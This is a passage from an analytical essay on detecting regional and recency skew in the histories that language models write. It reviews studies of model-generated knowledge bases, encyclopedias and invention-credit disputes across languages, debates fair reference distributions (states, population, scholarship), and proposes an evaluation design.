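Starting the search from Vannevar Bush could also have favoured Americans. Hu and colleagues argue that it made no difference, because general knowledge is so densely connected that a search from any well-known subject soon reaches the rest. Their search reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. This argument would be decisive if the search had run until it found no new names, but they stopped it after ten steps. A search that ends early could reach Kyoto and still find fewer Japanese people than Americans.

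Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested the effect of the starting point on a smaller scale. They had GPT-4.1-mini build databases about ancient Babylon from ten starting points, including King Hammurabi, the Hanging Gardens and the Akkadian language. The searches ended on their own after finding about 1,700 entities. Any two searches shared about a third of their combined names, the same overlap as between searches that all started from Hammurabi.

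The starting point therefore hardly mattered within one subject when the searches ran to completion. But these searches all started on the subject of Babylon and were restricted to it, so they cannot show whether an unrestricted search from a Nigerian novelist would produce the same share of Americans as one from Bush. Running a few such searches would be a simple way to check.

The language of the prompts mattered much more. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon search in ten languages. Among the searches that finished, the number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 6,016 in Russian, with 859 in Arabic and about 1,700 in English. On average, 58% of the entities in one English search had a close match in another, but only 22% did when the searches were in different languages. The ten-language comparison used only one search per language, but repeated English searches varied far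 less than searches in different languages did. All the GPTKB databases used English prompts, so their national shares describe what the models produce in English. Prompts in Hindi or Chinese might give quite different shares.

### Fame or history?

The nationality counts include anyone the models brought up, living or dead. In the GPT-4.1 database, footballer is the most common profession for Britons, Germans, Japanese, Italians and Russians, while for Indians it is politician, followed by actor. More than 75% of the 2.7 million dates fall after 1917. A person who lived under the Mali Empire or the Roman Republic has no modern nationality, so a model might correctly leave the field blank.

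Comparing these counts with today's population makes the problem worse because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, not all of the people counted are living. A fairer test of historical emphasis would select those who died before, say, 1900, and group them by the region where they lived. The databases are public and contain dates of death, so this test would not require querying a model again.

Dates from such a database also need careful reading. Ghosh and colleagues found large peaks in 1753 and 1758, the years when Carl Linnaeus published the founding works of botanical and zoological naming. More than 80% of the statements with those dates give the year when someone described a species. An evaluator who counted dates without reading the statements could mistake the peaks for a focal point in political history, such as the Seven Years' War.

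### The greatest leaders and writers

Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked questions closer to everyday use, such as "Who is the greatest leader?" They varied the adjective (greatest, most influential, most important, most famous or most impactful) and the category of person (15 in all, from poet to military leader). They put every combination to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-70B five times in each of ten languages, which gave 11,250 answers. Each answer named 5.8 people on average.

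In every category, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers. Gandhi appeared in 71% of answers about political figures, Alexander the Great in 85% of those about military leaders, and Shakespeare in 88% of those about writers. The next table sorts the ten most frequent names in five categories by continent, with Mexico and everything south of it counted as Latin America.

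| Category | Europe | United States | Asia | Africa | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Political figure | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Military leader | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Writer | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Philosopher | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lists of leaders are more varied than those of writers and philosophers. Asia has three of the ten military leaders (Genghis Khan, Sun Tzu and Saladin), but the only non-European writer is Gabriel García Márquez. The only Africans on the lists are Nelson Mandela and Hannibal. Even the more varied lists may have some framing skew, since Hannibal and Saladin are famous in Europe for fighting Romans and crusaders. A closer reading of the answers is needed to tell whether the models present them that way.

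Changing the language made little difference to the most popular names. Isaac Newton was the most frequent mathematician in all ten languages. Gandhi was the most frequent political figure in six. Mao Zedong came first in Russian and Chinese, and Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Less famous names varied more. Languages with similar vocabularies tended to produce similar answers, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 depending on the model.

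Goethals and Rhue measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every name appears equally often and approaches 1 if a single name gets nearly all the mentions. It was above 0.70 in every category. They call this a "superstar effect", but they did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers might be just as concentrated on Shakespeare and Einstein. The wording of the questions also invites a short list of the most famous names, and frequent names tend to crowd out rarer ones when a model generates text. The results show which names models mention most, but not whether models concentrate on them more than their sources or users do.

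The method may also have undercounted some regions. The researchers translated every answer into English and used software to find the names. They note that in earlier work such software was less reliable for Arabic names than for Western ones. Llama's English answers contained an average of 9.4 names, while its Arabic answers contained only 1.4. Some of that gap may come from the software rather than the model.

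### Encyclopedias written by models

Writing an encyclopedia gives a model more choice of subjects than listing ten names. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three models write about 1.3 million articles without looking anything up. Each model started with an article on Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote 120,000 each.

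Among the first 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low overlap to real differences in what the models have learned. But noise probably explains some of it, because even repeated searches with the same model shared only about a third of their names in the Babylon experiment, and three collections are bound to overlap less than two. Either way, a finding about which subjects one model selects may not apply to another.

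The researchers did not sort the subjects by country, but their smaller collections on three historical topics give some idea of how well Wikipedia covers the subjects that models choose. For DeepSeek-V3, Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects about the American civil rights movement and 70% of those about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Where an article existed, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted 17% of the American claims and 25% of the Southeast Asian ones. It contradicted 2.3% of the claims on each topic. A reader could therefore check less of what the model wrote about Southeast Asia, but these results are not evidence that it made more errors there.

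Saeed and Razniewski also told the models to write as a neutral, left-leaning or conservative author. On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words or word pieces than the conservative ones, which leaned towards the language of development. The share of checkable claims that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two viewpoints, so framing can change substantially while accuracy stays nearly the same. Choosing Dutch colonisation as the topic, however, already means viewing Southeast Asia through its contact with Europe.

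Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, with articles written or adapted by the Grok model. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares almost all of its 885,279 articles with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia is weaker evidence of what a model would choose, because 56% of the articles carry a notice saying their content comes from Wikipedia. Some of the others also contain copied passages, including one about an Indian power station that repeats Wikipedia's grammatical error.

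Grokipedia's makers seem to have selected subjects mainly by readership. Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles received 69% of that site's page views. Readers in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia accounted for 95% of the views of those articles. These readers may well look up the history of other countries, so the figures don't show which countries the articles cover. Still, selecting by the interests of English-speaking readers would probably exclude many subjects from countries that few of them look up.

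In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grokipedia's rewriting was concentrated in Wikipedia's best articles, especially those on biography, politics, society and history. Its historical articles may therefore differ more from Wikipedia's than its other articles do. Triedman and Mantzarlis did not report coverage by country, but they released their copy of the text, so someone could match the articles to countries and compare each country's share with its share of Wikipedia.

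### Who invented the radio?

Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer to such disputes depends on the language of the question. They used 21 inventions and discoveries with documented disputes over credit, and asked about each in 12 languages. They asked an open question of the form "Who invented X?" and a version that named two candidates, such as "Was radio invented by Popov or by Marconi?" They also reversed the order of the names to balance any advantage from coming first.

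In June 2026, the researchers asked 11 models (five Chinese, five American and one European) 1,380 questions five times each, with no other instructions and at a temperature of 0.7. Two language models then recorded which claimants each of 75,896 answers named, and neither assessed its own answers. They agreed on 98.4% of these decisions (a kappa of 0.95).

Most answers acknowledged the disagreement. About 60% presented credit for the invention as fully disputed, 35% favoured one claimant but mentioned a rival or some doubt, and 5% gave a single name as settled fact. Single-name answers were more common when the question offered no candidates (11.2%) than when it named two (3.1%). They were also more common for certain inventions, including insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the aeroplane (10%).

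For each claimant, Guey and colleagues chose the main language of the country most closely associated with the claim. The table compares how often answers in that language named the claimant with how often answers in the other eleven languages did. The differences are based on unrounded figures.

| Claimant and dispute | Associated language | In that language | In the others | Difference (points) |
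|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng, movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Choe Yun-ui, movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% | +11 |
| Bose, radio | Hindi | 36% | 29% | +7 |
| Gutenberg, movable type | German | 81% | 76% | +6 |
| Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Wright brothers, aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% | +2 |
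| Scheele, oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% | −1 |
| Paulescu, insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

The models mentioned the Wright brothers almost every time, so using English could hardly increase their mentions. Less dominant claimants often came up much more in their own language. This fits the study of great figures, where the leading names stayed much the same across languages and the lesser ones varied. But Nicolae Paulescu, a Romanian scientist with a claim to the discovery of insulin, came up no more often in Romanian than in other languages, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele came up no more often in Swedish.

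Across all claimants, the odds that an answer named someone were 1.80 times as high when it was in the language associated with that person (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). The odds are the probability of being named divided by the probability of not being named, so a ratio of 1.80 would raise a claimant's chance of being named from 50% to 64%, or from 90% to 94%. The average increase was 6.3 percentage points. The calculation adjusted for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence within the dispute and how much the claimant's home country commemorates them.

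Guey and colleagues tried several ways of making the effect disappear:

| Check | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Only questions that named no candidates | 3.01 |
| Only claimants whose language uses the Latin alphabet | 1.49 |
| Leaving out claimants named in at least 98% of answers | 1.88 |
| Using the second model's record of the names | 1.67 |
| Leaving out any one dispute | 1.48 to 1.93 |
| Leaving out any one of the 11 models | 1.71 to 1.91 |

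The Latin-alphabet check is included because the models recording the names might recognise "Попов" in a Russian answer more easily than a transliteration in another language. The effect is smaller among names spelled the same in every language, but still clear. The much larger odds ratio for questions without candidates matters most in practice, because someone who has never heard of Popov cannot list him as a candidate.

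Guey and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging as a control because its three main claimants are all associated with English. They expected language to make no difference and report little or no effect, but two of the claimants gained 4 points in English and the third gained 2. A gain of 6 points, like Antonio Meucci's, is therefore weak evidence on its own. The gains for Popov, Bi Sheng and Alberto Santos-Dumont are far larger than any in the control.

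It is less clear why the language of the question matters. The researchers counted eight kinds of official commemoration, such as holidays, stamps, statues and school curricula. The language effect was larger for claimants with more of these, but Choe Yun-ui, who had none, still gained 11 points in Korean. The researchers also measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Accounting for article length reduced the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50, and length had no clear effect of its own. Differences in how much Wikipedia's editions say about a claimant therefore explain little of the result. Other text in each language might explain more, but the researchers had no access to the training data. They also could not separate the effect of asking in Russian from that of answering in Russian, because the models nearly always replied in the language of the question.

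The study counts whether an answer names a claimant, so an answer that mentions Popov only to dismiss his claim counts the same as one that calls him the inventor. The disputes are mostly about Western science and technology, and nine of the twelve languages are European. Guey and colleagues suggest that models might also give each language's speakers a flattering account of more heated disputes about the past, but they did not test any.

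The study compares languages and national claims, but its published results also allow a small comparison of continents. In languages other than their own, the five claimants from Asia and Latin America appeared in an average of 57% of answers, while the 28 from continental Europe appeared in 81%. This gap disappears within the disputes over radio, movable type and the aeroplane, which have several rivals each and include all five claimants from Asia and Latin America. The five continental Europeans in those disputes also averaged 57%. The models named Bi Sheng in languages other than Chinese slightly more often than they named Johannes Gutenberg in languages other than German. These ten people are too few to rule out a regional skew, and none of the study's claimants is African.

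## What would a fair share of attention be?

A count of names or dates is skewed only in relation to a reference distribution, the division of attention that an evaluator treats as fair or expected. Britons make up 12.4% of the nationalities in the database extracted from GPT-4.1. That is far above their 0.8% share of the world's population, but below the share of research that historians at leading universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada devote to Britain and Ireland. Luke Clossey and Nicholas Guyatt put that share at almost a fifth in a survey published with the American Historical Association (2013).

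The choice of standard also affects results in research on invented characters. In *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues asked six leading models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. A model at 77% overshoots by 44 percentage points if the standard is the share of women among real American chief executives (33.0%), and by 27 if it is an equal split. A model at 40% would have too many women by the first standard and too few by the second. Across 12 places and six roles, switching from population shares to equal shares for each category changed the models' divergence scores by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same outputs.

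Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which describes what a population looks like, from a target, which is what the outputs ought to look like. Deriving a target from a reference requires an argument about whose representation counts and for what purpose. For example, Asia has 59% of the world's people, but that does not establish that it should get 59% of a world history.

Comparing a model with its sources seems to avoid the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define bias as an observed share minus an ideal share, so the ideal cancels out when they compare outputs with training data:

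shift = (output − ideal) − (source − ideal) = output − source

If Europe gets 50% of the source text and 60% of the model's text, its share has risen by 10 points, whatever share would be fair. But whether that rise counts as amplification depends on the fair share. If the fair share is 40%, the skew has grown from 10 points to 20, whereas if it is 70%, the skew has shrunk from 20 points to 10.

### Counting states and counting people

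The simplest reference gives every present-day state an equal share. It suits national histories, because someone who asks about Malawi deserves as full an answer as someone who asks about France. It is also easy to apply, since the United Nations publishes a list of its 193 members. But equal shares give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much attention as India, with more than 1.4 billion. They also depend on recent politics. Africa had four of the UN's 51 founding members in 1945, or 8%, and has 54 of 193 today, or 28%. Under this reference, its fair share of a history of the 15th century would have more than tripled since 1945, even if historians had learned nothing new about the period.

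Dividing attention by population gives equal weight to each person rather than each state. Zheng and colleagues use this standard for invented characters, presuming that everyone in a place has equal weight unless someone defends a reason to distinguish between them. On a Simon Fraser University page, Clossey and Guyatt describe population shares as what each region would get "if history were a truly democratic enterprise". INED, France's demographic institute, publishes current figures in its table *All countries*, which uses the 2024 revision of World Population Prospects, still the UN Population Division's latest edition.

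Today's population is a poor guide to the past, though. Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and has 9% now, while Africa's share has risen from about 8% to 19%. A history of the 19th century that followed the current figures would give Africa twice as much space as Europe, even though Europe had three times as many people then.

An evaluator can correct this by counting the people who lived in each period, which also changes how strong recency bias appears. The world had roughly 0.3 billion people in the year 1000, 1 billion in 1800 and 7.5 billion in 2016. Standard estimates for the years between these dates put about 60% of the person-years lived from 1000 to 2016 after 1800. Between 60% and 80% of the dates in Wikipedia's national histories fall after 1800, depending on the edition, so the editions least focused on recent history roughly match this reference.

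Sharing attention by population is difficult because estimates for earlier periods are unreliable. The UN's annual series starts in 1950, so earlier figures come from reconstructions such as HYDE, a Dutch database of past population and land use. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million people to more than 100 million. The Americas' fair share of a history of that decade would be about 2% under the low estimate and about 20% under the high one.

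### Following the evidence or the historians

Surviving evidence limits what historians can write, but it is a flawed guide to how much attention a region should get. What survives depends partly on the events that a history should explain. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books at Maní in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are known today. If evaluators set fair shares by counting surviving books, the Maya would get less attention because their books were destroyed.

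Surviving evidence is also hard to count. One stand-in is a database of 2.29 million notable people recorded on Wikipedia and Wikidata. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) used it to estimate past incomes, but only for Europe and North America, because the database covers other regions too poorly. The database reflects both which records survived and whom Wikipedia's editors chose to write about, so an evaluator who relied on it would partly be judging a model against its own training data.

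Published scholarship is arguably a better reference, since historians have examined the evidence and decided what deserves study. Clossey and Guyatt sorted almost 2,400 historians in 57 departments by the regions they had published on. Europe, the United States and Canada accounted for more than three-quarters of the research. East Asia had 5.8%, sub-Saharan Africa 3.8%, South Asia 2.5% and Southeast Asia 0.9%. In the United Kingdom, 84% of historians worked on Britain, Europe or North America, where 16% of the world's people lived.

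These figures cover only three countries. Historians tend to study their own country, so adding those who work in China, India or Nigeria would change the shares. The sample is also not representative of the three countries. According to Simon Fraser University's *Methods*, the researchers used academic rankings to choose 15 to 20 departments from each. This gives Britain and Canada as much weight as the United States, which has far more historians.

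Robert Townsend's survey for the American Historical Association (2015) used a directory that covers most American history departments. In 2015, 41.2% of the listed historians specialised in the United States, 32.2% in Europe, 9.4% in Asia and 7.4% in Latin America, with nearly 5% each for Africa and the Middle East. The two surveys differ widely on Europe, which accounts for 52% of the research in one and 32% of the specialists in the other. Both are more than a decade old.

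### Asking people what mattered

We could also let people decide what matters in a history of their own past. Psychologists have gathered data on this since the 1990s, when James Liu and others asked students in six Asian and six Western societies to name the most important events and people in world history. Liu, Paez and colleagues repeated the survey in 12 more countries, including China, India, Brazil and East Timor, for *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009). Each student named up to five people from the past thousand years and seven events that they would teach in a seminar.

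The Second World War came first in 10 of the 12 countries. On average, 72% of the events were from the 20th or 21st century, and Western societies accounted for 40% of all nominations. In the earlier survey, Western students had almost ignored the rest of the world, while Asian students had named their own national heroes alongside Western events and people.

Neither round included an African country. Among students in Cape Verde and Mozambique, *Hope in Africa?* later found the same emphasis on war, recent events and the West, tempered by attention to colonisation and independence. *Social representations of history, wars and politics* surveyed 1,179 students in Latin America, Europe and West Africa, who generally rated European and North American events as more important than others.

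Using these students' answers as the standard would therefore build in much of the Eurocentrism that an evaluator wants to detect. The students may have absorbed it from the same schoolbooks, films and news that shape a model's training data. Their answers also reflect recent news. Liu and colleagues collected them between 2003 and 2006, and the Iraq War was among the ten most frequently named events in eight countries.

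Asking each country how much it contributed to world history doesn't establish its fair share of attention. *We Made History* asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. National averages ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia and added up to 1,156%. An evaluator could scale them down to total 100%, but Russia would still get more than five times Switzerland's share simply because its students gave a higher number. Combining countries' views of world events is also difficult. *Cross-Cultural Dimensions of Meaning in the Evaluation of Events in World History?* compared students' judgements in 30 societies and found no universal agreement on what the events meant.

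### One list, three verdicts

The same model answers can over-represent a region by one reference and under-represent it by another. The table takes the ten military leaders that models named most often in Goethals and Rhue's study and compares each region's share of them with three references. Clossey and Guyatt combine the Middle East with North Africa, so the scholarship shares for Asia and Africa are ranges.

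| Region | Models' list | Equal share per state | Population, 2026 | Scholarship, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 40% | 22% | 9% | 52% |
| United States and Canada | 20% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Asia | 30% | 24% | 59% | 11–14% |
| Africa | 10% | 28% | 19% | 4–7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0% | 17% | 8% | 5% |
| Oceania | 0% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Total error | | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

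The last row uses a formula from *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a study of skin tones in generated images:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is a region's share of the list and qᵢ is its share of the reference, so a perfect match scores 0. For the scholarship column, the calculation divides the Middle East and North Africa equally between Asia and Africa.

Europe gets nearly twice its share of attention when shares are based on states, more than four times its share when they are based on population, and less than its share when they are based on scholarship. Asia gets more than its share by states, about half its share by population, and more than twice its share by scholarship. Africa gets less than its share by states and by population, but more by scholarship. Someone defending the models could therefore use scholarship as the reference and report a small error tilted slightly against Europe,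 while a critic could use population and report an error four times as large in Europe's favor.

Smaller decisions also affect the result. If the benchmark were Townsend's directory, in which 32% of American historians specialise in Europe, the list would contain too many Europeans after all. Saladin counts as Asian here because he was born in what is now Iraq, but he built his power in Cairo. Counting him as African would put Asia below its share by states and Africa slightly above its share by population.

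The list has only ten names, so Latin America's shortfall could be due to chance, even though it appears under all three references. Ten names drawn at random in proportion to today's population would include no Latin Americans 43% of the time.

### States that did not exist yet

Most references need a rule for assigning past events to regions, and modern borders are often a poor one. The medieval empire of Ghana lay in what are now Mauritania and Mali, hundreds of kilometres from the modern country that took its name. The kingdom of Kongo covered parts of today's Angola, Democratic Republic of Congo and Republic of Congo. Kongo counts three times if all three national histories include it, but may hardly count at all if each leaves it out as part of a neighbour's past.

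An evaluator could divide Kongo among the three states, much as Clossey and Guyatt divided a historian who worked on several regions among those regions. The evaluator could also ask about fixed places instead of states, as in the Seshat databank. The history of the lower Congo can then be covered in every century, whoever ruled there. However, people may not recognise a place-based history as their own. Under this rule, Byzantine Constantinople belongs to Turkey's past as fully as Ottoman Istanbul does, but 35% of the Turkish students in the 2009 survey named the conquest of the city among the main events of world history.

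Basing the reference on public opinion would not give earlier history more attention either. None of the ten events Indian students named most often was an Indian event from before independence in 1947, despite the country's ancient civilisation. Liu and colleagues conclude that people remember the founding of their present state rather than of their civilisation. Measured against such a survey, a model that started India's history in 1947 would not appear skewed.

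### Histories with few exact dates

Great Zimbabwe, the stone-built capital of a southern African state, flourished between about the 11th and 15th centuries. Archaeologists can describe its walls, cattle and gold trade with the coast, but no written record names its rulers, so even a long and accurate account might contain no exact year.

Oral traditions often preserve the names of rulers without dates. Historians can estimate when a dynasty began by multiplying the number of reigns by a typical reign length, but the result is rough. Fifteen reigns span 225 years if they averaged 15 years each, and 375 years if they averaged 25.

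The unit of attention therefore matters as much as the reference. If an evaluator expects equal numbers of dated events for Zimbabwe and France, a model can meet the standard only by inventing some. Equal word counts are more achievable, because archaeology supports a full account of how people lived. Surviving evidence works better here as an upper limit than as a target, since it shows how much a model could write without making things up. A model that gave Great Zimbabwe one sentence would be far below that limit.

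### Should a model mirror scholarship?

One argument for having models follow current scholarship is that a model has done no archaeological or archival work of its own, so it has no independent grounds for deciding that historians have misjudged what matters. Another is that readers can check an account that follows published research. Wikipedia has a similar rule that an article should give each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, but the rule doesn't cover how much attention each country gets.

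Critics reply that the distribution of scholarship reflects who got hired as well as what deserves study. Clossey and Guyatt describe a meeting at a major university where a historian proposed a post in African or East Asian history, fields in which her department had nobody. Colleagues told her that a new hire might feel "isolated". Zheng and colleagues argue similarly that the current proportion of women among chief executives results from education, hiring and discrimination, so measuring it accurately does not make it the right standard unless the purpose is to reproduce the workforce. By the same reasoning, a model should mirror the profession when someone asks what historians study, but not necessarily when they ask what happened in the 15th century.

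The parallel is imperfect, because a model can invent a chief executive of any description, but an account of the 15th century has to rest on research. Defenders of scholarship can also argue that the profession is correcting itself. According to Townsend, specialists in Europe fell from 39% of American history faculty in 1975 to 32.2% in 2015, and every continent outside Europe and North America reached its highest share in those 40 years. But the share working on the United States barely changed, and the shift in hiring toward other regions may have stalled. In Clossey and Guyatt's survey, 39% of American assistant professors worked on the wider world, compared with 38% of associate professors. In the United Kingdom, the figure was 16% for junior historians and 24% for those in mid-career.

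The critics are more persuasive about how much attention each region should get, while the defenders are more persuasive about what an account should say. Even 0.9% of the surveyed historians is equivalent to about 22 people working full-time on Southeast Asia, and their books contain far more than a model needs for a page on Vietnam. A model can therefore follow specialists on what happened in Vietnam without giving it the same small share of attention that historians do. This compromise addresses coverage skew, but it does not answer Chakrabarty's argument that European categories shape even histories of India by Indian scholars. If he is right, a model could give every region a fair share of space and still inherit framing skew from the best books on each.

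## How should an evaluation detect regional skew across continents?

Researchers have extracted dates from Wikipedia's national histories and asked models to name great leaders and inventors. No published study appears to have extracted dates or events from national histories written by models. Saeed and Razniewski come closest, because they released every article in their model-written encyclopedias, and anyone could run a date extractor on them. However, the models reached most of their subjects by following links, so the collection was not designed to include a history of every country written to the same instructions.

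*World Historical past Via the Lens of AI* (Jun, 2023) used a simpler test, asking three models for the most important events of 1910. None mentioned Japan's annexation of Korea. Results for one year from three old models cannot establish a pattern, but the test is easy to repeat for other years.

A full evaluation would have to combine methods that researchers have so far used separately. Nobody has run the design proposed below as a whole.

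### Two kinds of prompt

An open prompt requests a history of the world without naming a country, which leaves the balance between regions to the model. The evaluator then measures each continent's share of the events. A national prompt requests a history of one country, and the evaluator repeats it for all 193 members of the United Nations. This shows what the model writes about Malawi when prompted for its history, which an open prompt may never reveal.

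A single open prompt, such as a request for the 20 most important events in world history, would probably return mostly recent events. Asking about each century separately would keep recency bias from hiding differences between continents.

The evaluator should also vary the format of the requested text. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a benchmark of 500 contested events, and asked five models about each event in 11 formats. The models departed from the factual account most often in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often in fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. The benchmark measures distortion rather than coverage, but short formats force a model to leave things out, which could affect some regions more than others.

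An evaluation needs a rule for assigning events to continents. Spanish soldiers' capture of the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532 took place in South America but involved people from two continents. The simplest solution is to keep two counts, one by place and one by participants, and to split each event in the second count equally among the participants' continents. A model that mentions South America only when Europeans arrive would do much better on the first count than on the second.

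For national histories, the evaluator would calculate three figures.

The first is evenness, measured with the same entropy score as in the comparison of Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, but by century instead of by decade. A history that lists 30 events between 1000 and 1999 would score 1 if three fell in every century. It would score about 0.66 if 14 fell in the 20th century, eight in the 19th and the other eight were spread over six earlier centuries. Decades are too short for a list of this length. Even if all 30 events fell in different decades, the score could not exceed 0.74, because 70 of the 100 decades would be empty.

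The second figure is the share of events before 1500. Unlike evenness, it can include events before the year 1000, so coverage of the Maya cities or the kingdom of Aksum counts. It also shows whether an imbalance favors earlier or later periods. A history confined to the Middle Ages and one confined to the last two centuries could have the same evenness score.

The third, for countries outside Europe, is the share of events involving European actors. The evaluator might count anyone acting for a European government, company, army or church, and would have to decide in advance when settlers stop counting as Europeans. Even a fair history of Ghana will include some of these events, because the British conquered Asante, so the evaluator needs a comparison, such as the share in a history by specialists. It is best to report the share separately for the periods before and after Europeans arrived.

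A sample in *RAT* (2024), a paper about retrieval, shows why all three figures are useful. In the sample, a model wrote a short history of the United States without looking anything up. The section on the pre-Columbian era names the Apache, Sioux, Iroquois and Cherokee and describes how they lived, but its only date is the arrival of European explorers in the 15th century. A date extractor would therefore miss the Native American history that a reader would see.

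The third figure can detect only part of framing skew. It would record that Britain was involved in the removal of the Benin Bronzes, but not whether the model described a purchase or a looting, the fault that Bu and colleagues found. An evaluation could detect more by recording who does what to whom. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compares the two encyclopedias' networks of actors and relations on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The networks were largely similar, but Grokipedia's language was more moralising and more focused on conflict. The same method could count how often Africans or Asians are the subject or the object of a sentence in national histories. The difference in language suggests that someone would still have to check word choice, especially adjectives.

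### Why every history should be the same length

The z-scores that Samoilenko and colleagues used to find focal points in Wikipedia grow with the square root of the number of dates, so heavily covered countries get higher scores for the same proportional excess. If every history contains 30 events, this advantage largely disappears. Malawi and France then get the same z-score for the same excess in the same decade, and chance lowers their evenness scores by similar amounts. If a country's 30 events fell at random across ten equally likely centuries, chance would lower its evenness score by about 0.07 on average.

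Histories may still differ in length, because a model may not produce 30 datable events for every country. The prompt should ask for up to 30, since a strict quota could encourage the model to invent events for Tuvalu or Bhutan. The evaluator can record any shortfall as a result. To compare evenness fairly, the evaluator would then randomly draw the same number of events from each history, up to the number in the shortest one.

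Fixing the length also hides differences in volume. If the prompt asks for 800 words on every country, Malawi and France get equal space even if the model could write ten times as much about France. To measure the difference, an evaluation could also ask for a history with no length limit and count the words. A second method is to request the fixed-length history many times and count the distinct events across all the answers. If ten histories of France mention 140 different events in total and ten histories of Malawi mention 45, the model has more material on France to draw from.

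### Turning prose into dates

The Wikipedia study found dates by searching for four-digit numbers. This suited millions of dates in European languages, but it could miss half the events in a short history of Mali, which might date them only by century. An extractor should therefore also accept centuries and spans of centuries. It would count an event in "the 15th century" once for that century, and a process lasting from the 11th century to the 15th as a fifth of an event in each of the five centuries.

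Dates before the Common Era also need care. Searching for four digits turns "1200 BCE" into the year 1200, which moves an event forward by 24 centuries. Samoilenko and colleagues found a few such errors in their own sample. Other calendars cause similar problems. The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, which is 656 in the Islamic calendar, so a four-digit search would miss the Islamic date. Nepal's Kot massacre happened in 1846, or 1903 in the Bikram Sambat calendar, and an extractor that didn't convert the date would put it in the wrong century. Chinese sources often date events by a ruler's reign. *AI Historian* (2026), which describes a system for assembling chronologies from scattered historical texts, lists the first year of Qin Er Shi's reign alongside 209 BCE.

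A second language model could do most of this conversion if it also copied out the words each date came from. Human checkers would then examine a sample from every continent and century, because a second model that worked well on European history but badly on Asian history would create its own skew. The first model should not have to fill in a table with a column for years, because it might make up dates to fill empty cells.

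Some dates will be false and others impossible to check. Saeed and Razniewski separated these cases by marking each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. For GPT-5-mini, they grouped subjects by the number of links from the starting article. At one link, Wikipedia had an article on every sampled subject, and 4% of the claims could not be decided from it. At six links, it had articles on only 51% of the subjects, and 43% of the claims about those subjects could not be decided. The share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%, so obscurity mainly made claims harder to check.

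Discarding every event that Wikipedia cannot confirm would therefore be a mistake. Suppose a model lists 30 events in Malian history, 15 of them before 1500, and Wikipedia has no evidence for or against ten of the early ones. Removing those ten would cut the share before 1500 from 50% to 25%, and the model would appear to have inherited a skew that the evaluator had introduced. It would be better to remove only refuted events and report the results with and without the undecided ones.

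Even specialist reference works have gaps. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites for subjects missing from Wikipedia and found no usable evidence on 28% of those subjects.

### Repeated answers and other languages

A model can give a different history each time, so one answer per country is too few. If an early kingdom appears in 20% of a model's histories, five answers have a 33% chance of all omitting it, while 20 answers have only about a 1% chance. Developers do not always offer a way to make answers repeatable. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), OpenAI's interface has no seed setting for this, so the researchers ran GPT-5.2 five times and measured the variation.

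Generating a thousand histories of Chad reduces uncertainty about how a model describes Chad, but not about how it describes other countries. An evaluator of national histories should therefore treat all answers about one country as a related group when calculating margins of error. Guey and colleagues grouped answers this way in their study of disputes over inventions, because they had tens of thousands of answers but only 21 disputes.

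The evaluator should ask about each country in English, in one of its main languages and in an unrelated language. Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Amharic would extend the test beyond the European languages that dominate existing studies. Length limits should count events rather than tokens, because the same content can take more tokens in one script than in another. A token limit that allows a full account in English could allow only half of one in Amharic.

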